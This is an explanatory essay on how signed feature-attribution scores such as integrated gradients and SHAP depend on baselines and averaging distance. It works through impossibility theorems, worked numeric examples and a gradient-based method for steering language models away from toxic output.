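According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. But the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the prompt and the baseline, not to the prompt's output itself. If the target's lead is 3 for the prompt and 5 for the baseline, the words' scores add up to −2, even though the target wins. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero.

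In practice, a program averages the gradient at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They also point out that layer-wise relevance propagation can give different scores for two networks that produce the same output for every input, while integrated gradients gives the same scores because it depends only on the function the network computes.

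In one example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a network graded the severity of an eye disease from photographs of the retina. The baseline was a black image, so the scores compare each pixel with black. The edges of lesions had positive scores and the interiors had negative ones, and Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that the network focuses on the edges. A doctor would rather compare a lesion with healthy tissue, and some of the scores could change sign with that baseline.

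### Averaging over orders

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, basing it on Shapley values from game theory. SHAP starts with no known features, adds them one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. The result depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders.

Suppose a sentiment model scores an empty text 0, "good" 2, "not" −1 and "not good" −3. If "good" is added first, it raises the score by 2, and "not" then lowers it by 5. If "not" is added first, it lowers the score by 1, and "good" then lowers it by 2. The average changes are 0 for "good" and −3 for "not". They add up to −3, as completeness requires, but "good" gets 0 even though it changes the output in both orders. Erasure, which removes "good" from the full phrase, gives "good" −2.

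The method also needs a rule for computing the model's output when a feature is missing. Lundberg and Lee average the output over inputs that share the known features. Because this is hard to compute, they often treat the features as independent and fill in the missing ones with values from other examples. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the two rules give the same result only if the features are independent.

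For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP score has a simple form:

score = weight × (value − average value)

Suppose the output rises by 2 for every unit of x, and x is 1 while its average is 3. The score is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. The negative sign is correct because x is below its average, which lowers the output. But someone who saw the negative score and reduced x to raise the output would lower it further.

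Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the total among several features. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂). Both features are 0 in the baseline, and the input has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature ½, because whichever feature changes second produces the whole increase. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

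### Steering a model with signed scores

Some methods need a signed score. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025; published at ACL, July 2026) uses integrated gradients to steer a model, which means changing its behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs.

They start from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred (for example, a harmless one) and one dispreferred (a toxic one). The quantity they explain is

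log P(preferred response) − log P(dispreferred response)

This extends the target's lead over the foil from single words to whole responses. Words with positive scores favour the preferred response, and words with negative scores favour the other.

For text, they select the three words with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. They replace each group separately with a baseline and record how the activations change in every layer. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, reduces the changes from fifty examples to one direction per group and layer. The steering vector is the first group's direction minus the second's. They could not have formed the two groups with a gradient norm.

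The PCA step can lose the sign again. A principal component is a line through the data, so a vector and its negative are equally valid. A program has to pick the one that points the right way, for instance by comparing it with the average change, but the formulas for the steering vector don't include this choice.

To check the scores, Nguyen and colleagues removed the selected words from prompts in TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Two models favoured the preferred answer considerably more when the words with the most negative scores were removed, and less when those with the most positive scores were removed. This is good evidence that the signs were right for those groups of words, but the test favours integrated gradients because removing a word is close to the change the method describes. Nguyen and colleagues used only five points along the line, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did when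 integrated gradients ranked words about as badly as chance.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B in percent. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning, and CAA is an older steering method. FaithEval tests whether answers stick to a given text, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen (toxicity) | FaithEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.15 | 51.19 | 68.00 | 69.27 |
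| LoRA | 40.67 | 58.78 | 69.93 | 67.69 |
| CAA | 44.62 | 58.89 | 69.32 | 51.49 |
| GrAInS | 47.37 | 60.98 | 70.94 | 69.15 |

(The paper's text gives the improvement on Toxigen as both 7.79 and 9.89 points, but by the table it is 9.79.) The results for Qwen2.5 7B are similar, except that LoRA is slightly ahead on FaithEval. The method improves behaviour with almost no loss of general knowledge, but this comparison doesn't isolate the role of the sign, because it doesn't include a version of the method with unsigned scores. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of baseline can affect the scores and that the steering isn't guaranteed to correct the model.

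### A curve that rises and then falls

The baseline can change the sign of a score even when the function has only one feature. For example, f(x) = x(3 − x) rises until x = 1.5 and then falls. At x = 2, the output is 2 and the gradient is −1.

| Score at x = 2 | Value | Change for which the sign is right |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −2 | Reducing x to 1.9 raises the output from 2 to 2.09 |
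| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | +2 | Reducing x to 0 lowers the output from 2 to 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 1.5 | −0.25 | Reducing x to 1.5 raises the output from 2 to 2.25 |

These signs are all correct, but a small increase in x would lower the output, so it would be a mistake to use the +2 as evidence that the increase would raise it.

### Why a score may be no better than a guess

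The function g(x) = x is also 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 2. Any complete method with baseline 0 must therefore give it a score of +2 at x = 2, the same as x(3 − x). But near x = 2, g(x) rises as x increases while x(3 − x) falls, so someone who sees only the score can't tell which function it came from.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their main theorem has three conditions:

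- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich. It has to include models that behave in the way we want to test near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.
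- The baseline includes at least some values outside the neighbourhood of the input that we are asking about.

A user who sees only the scores has to decide between two ways the output might respond to a feature, such as rising or falling as the feature increases. Under the three conditions, no way of reading the scores can guarantee that the user's accuracy rates for rising and falling models add up to more than 100%. Flipping a coin gives that total (50% and 50%), as does always answering "rising" (100% and 0%).

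The proof works like the example. However a model behaves near the input, we can change its behavior further away to give the score any value. Linearity lets us do this for one feature at a time. Two models that respond to a feature in opposite ways can therefore have the same score, and so can a model that responds to the feature and one that ignores it.

The theorem limits what a user can infer from integrated gradients and SHAP scores. Sarpong and Commey misread it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but these methods satisfy the two requirements involved.

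It is also a worst-case result. It doesn't show that the signs are usually wrong for networks people actually train. Someone who knows more about the model, for instance that its output never falls as income rises, can do better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore consider an average over simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input is x = 1. They claim that if the nth power of the baseline values averages between ½ and 1, the score and the gradient have different signs in at least a quarter of the models.

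Their proof also needs the baseline values to average 0, a condition missing from the statement. With n = 2 and a baseline that is −0.8 or +0.8 with equal probability, both conditions hold, and the signs differ in about 31% of the models. If the baseline is always +0.8, only the stated condition holds, and the signs differ in about 2%. The claim is false as stated, but the corrected example shows again how much the results depend on the baseline.

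### Tests on tables and images

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular data sets (on subjects such as wine and credit approval) and three image data sets. For twenty examples per data set, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded which direction gave the higher output on average. They then tested how well the feature's score predicted that direction. In a second task, they tested how well the size of the score predicted whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

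SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all of these tests. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method did about as well as guessing on the images. None of the data sets contained text.

The test in the first task used the score's sign without considering whether the feature was above or below its baseline, which explains part of the failure more simply than the theorem does. For a linear model, SHAP multiplies a feature's weight by its value minus its average, so the score and the weight have opposite signs whenever the value is below average. If the test ignores this, SHAP would do little better than guessing even on a linear model, and so would integrated gradients with the average as its baseline.

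They also found that integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's lowest value, which fits this explanation because no feature can be below that baseline. But the explanation can't account for the image results, where the baseline was black and no pixel can be darker.

### Running the model many times

Instead of these scores, Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model on many changed inputs. To test whether the output depends on a feature, one sets the feature to random values near its current value and checks whether the output ever changes. This test gives no false positives, because changing a feature the model doesn't use never changes the output.

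To know how many tries are enough, one needs a limit L on how fast the output can change. If the output changes by ε somewhere within a range of width δ, it must differ from its original value over a stretch about 2ε/L wide. Each random try lands there with a probability of about 2ε/(Lδ). After n tries, the probability of having noticed the change is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, each try has a 40% chance of success, and five tries give a 92% chance of at least one success. But the number of tries grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues need roughly 20,000 runs for a more than 90% chance of detecting a change. They accept that this is inefficient, but the method tests exactly what the user wants to know.

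### How far from the input to look

Integrated gradients averages the gradient all the way to the baseline, but you can also stop earlier. For f(x) = x(3 − x), the average gradient between x = 2 and a point t below it is 1 − t, which is positive if t is less than 1, zero if t is 1, and negative if t is greater than 1.

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, prove that, in general, the sign of the averaged gradient can depend on how far the averaging extends. They break the network's output down into slow and fast variations. Taking the gradient amplifies the fast variations and averaging suppresses them, so the mixture of slow and fast variations in the result changes with the averaging distance. They conclude that the sign of the averaged gradient does not necessarily match the sign of the contribution.

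When the average gradient changes sign as the distance grows, it passes through zero, and an important pixel can seem not to matter. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore recommend averaging squared gradients. In the example with t = 1, the average squared gradient is ⅓, so the feature still gets a nonzero score. Squaring makes sense for finding pixels that matter, but it removes the direction, as a norm does. Someone who needs the direction can keep the sign and state the distance, because every sign in the example is correct for the change it covers.

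*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) gives the opposite advice, which is to rely on the gradient's sign. It calls a score locally faithful if a positive sign means that the output rises when the feature increases slightly and falls when it decreases slightly, and a negative sign means the reverse. For a smooth classifier with continuous features, the gradient is always locally faithful, and no other locally faithful score can have the opposite sign to it. By this definition, the score of +2 for f(x) = x(3 − x) is not locally faithful.

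The result doesn't include a bound on how small "a little" has to be. In one of Potyka and colleagues' examples, a classifier gives higher probabilities to values further from 0 in either direction. At x = −0.5 the probability is 0.56. Increasing x to 0 lowers it to 0.50, but increasing x further to 1 raises it to 0.73, so no single sign is right for both changes. They note that health risks can behave this way, since both low and high blood pressure can be warning signs. If the output only rises or only falls as a feature increases, the gradient's sign is right at any distance.

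They also compared several methods on logistic regression, where the weights show the direction of each feature's effect. The table gives the average rank correlation between the weights and the scores on three data sets. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for slightly altered inputs.

| Data set | Gradient | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.166 |
| Banknotes | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.073 |
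| Breast cancer | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.272 |

Potyka and colleagues conclude that SHAP can be highly misleading for continuous features. The low correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look, because SHAP doesn't try to recover the weights, and its sign also depends on whether a patient's value is above or below average. We would expect low correlations even if SHAP worked perfectly. We would also expect the gradient's perfect result, since in logistic regression the gradient is always a positive multiple of the weights.

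The two theories agree about small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can reliably show whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature, and that SHAP and integrated gradients are not guaranteed to do so.

### A word has no slightly larger version

Income and blood pressure can rise a little, but a word can't. A prompt contains "dog" or it doesn't.

Potyka and colleagues' result applies to each coordinate of a word's embedding, because each can change slightly. But the changed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. A reader also wants one sign for "dog" rather than one for each of several hundred coordinates, so someone has to choose a direction in which to move them all. Potyka and colleagues limit their claim to continuous features, and they blame the gradient's problems with text and images on the data being discrete.

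The impossibility theorem also doesn't apply directly to removing a word. It assumes an interval of values around the input. Bilodeau and colleagues say it could be extended to features with more than a few discrete values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. If it is the only word in the prompt, completeness guarantees that its score has the right sign for its removal, because the score must equal the output with the word minus the output with the baseline in its place.

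The guarantee no longer holds when there is a second word. "Good" in "not good" had a SHAP score of 0, although removing it would change the output by 2. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example from medicine, where researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain admission rules for cancer trials had no effect on the measured survival benefit. That conclusion may be wrong because a rule, like a word, is either present or absent, and its effect may depend on the other rules.

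We can also treat the word's position as the feature, with the whole vocabulary as its possible values. The theorem's reasoning applies here too, so a score that compares "dog" with a zero vector doesn't determine what would happen if the prompt contained "puppy" or "baby" instead.

Sundararajan and colleagues admit that a zero embedding is not a valid input for a text model. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word. But the line from zero to the embedding of "dog" passes through embeddings that belong to no word, and integrated gradients averages the gradients at all of them. SHAP doesn't use these intermediate points, but it does run the model on texts with some words missing or replaced. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such unfamiliar combinations can distort the scores.

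Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report the reference they used along with the scores. For the prompt about the dog, that would mean writing that "dog" raises the lead of "barking" over "crying" compared with a zero vector. Someone interested in particular alternatives can also run the model on them. Trying fifty replacements for "dog" takes 51 runs, and each replacement shows whether that specific change raises or lowers the lead.
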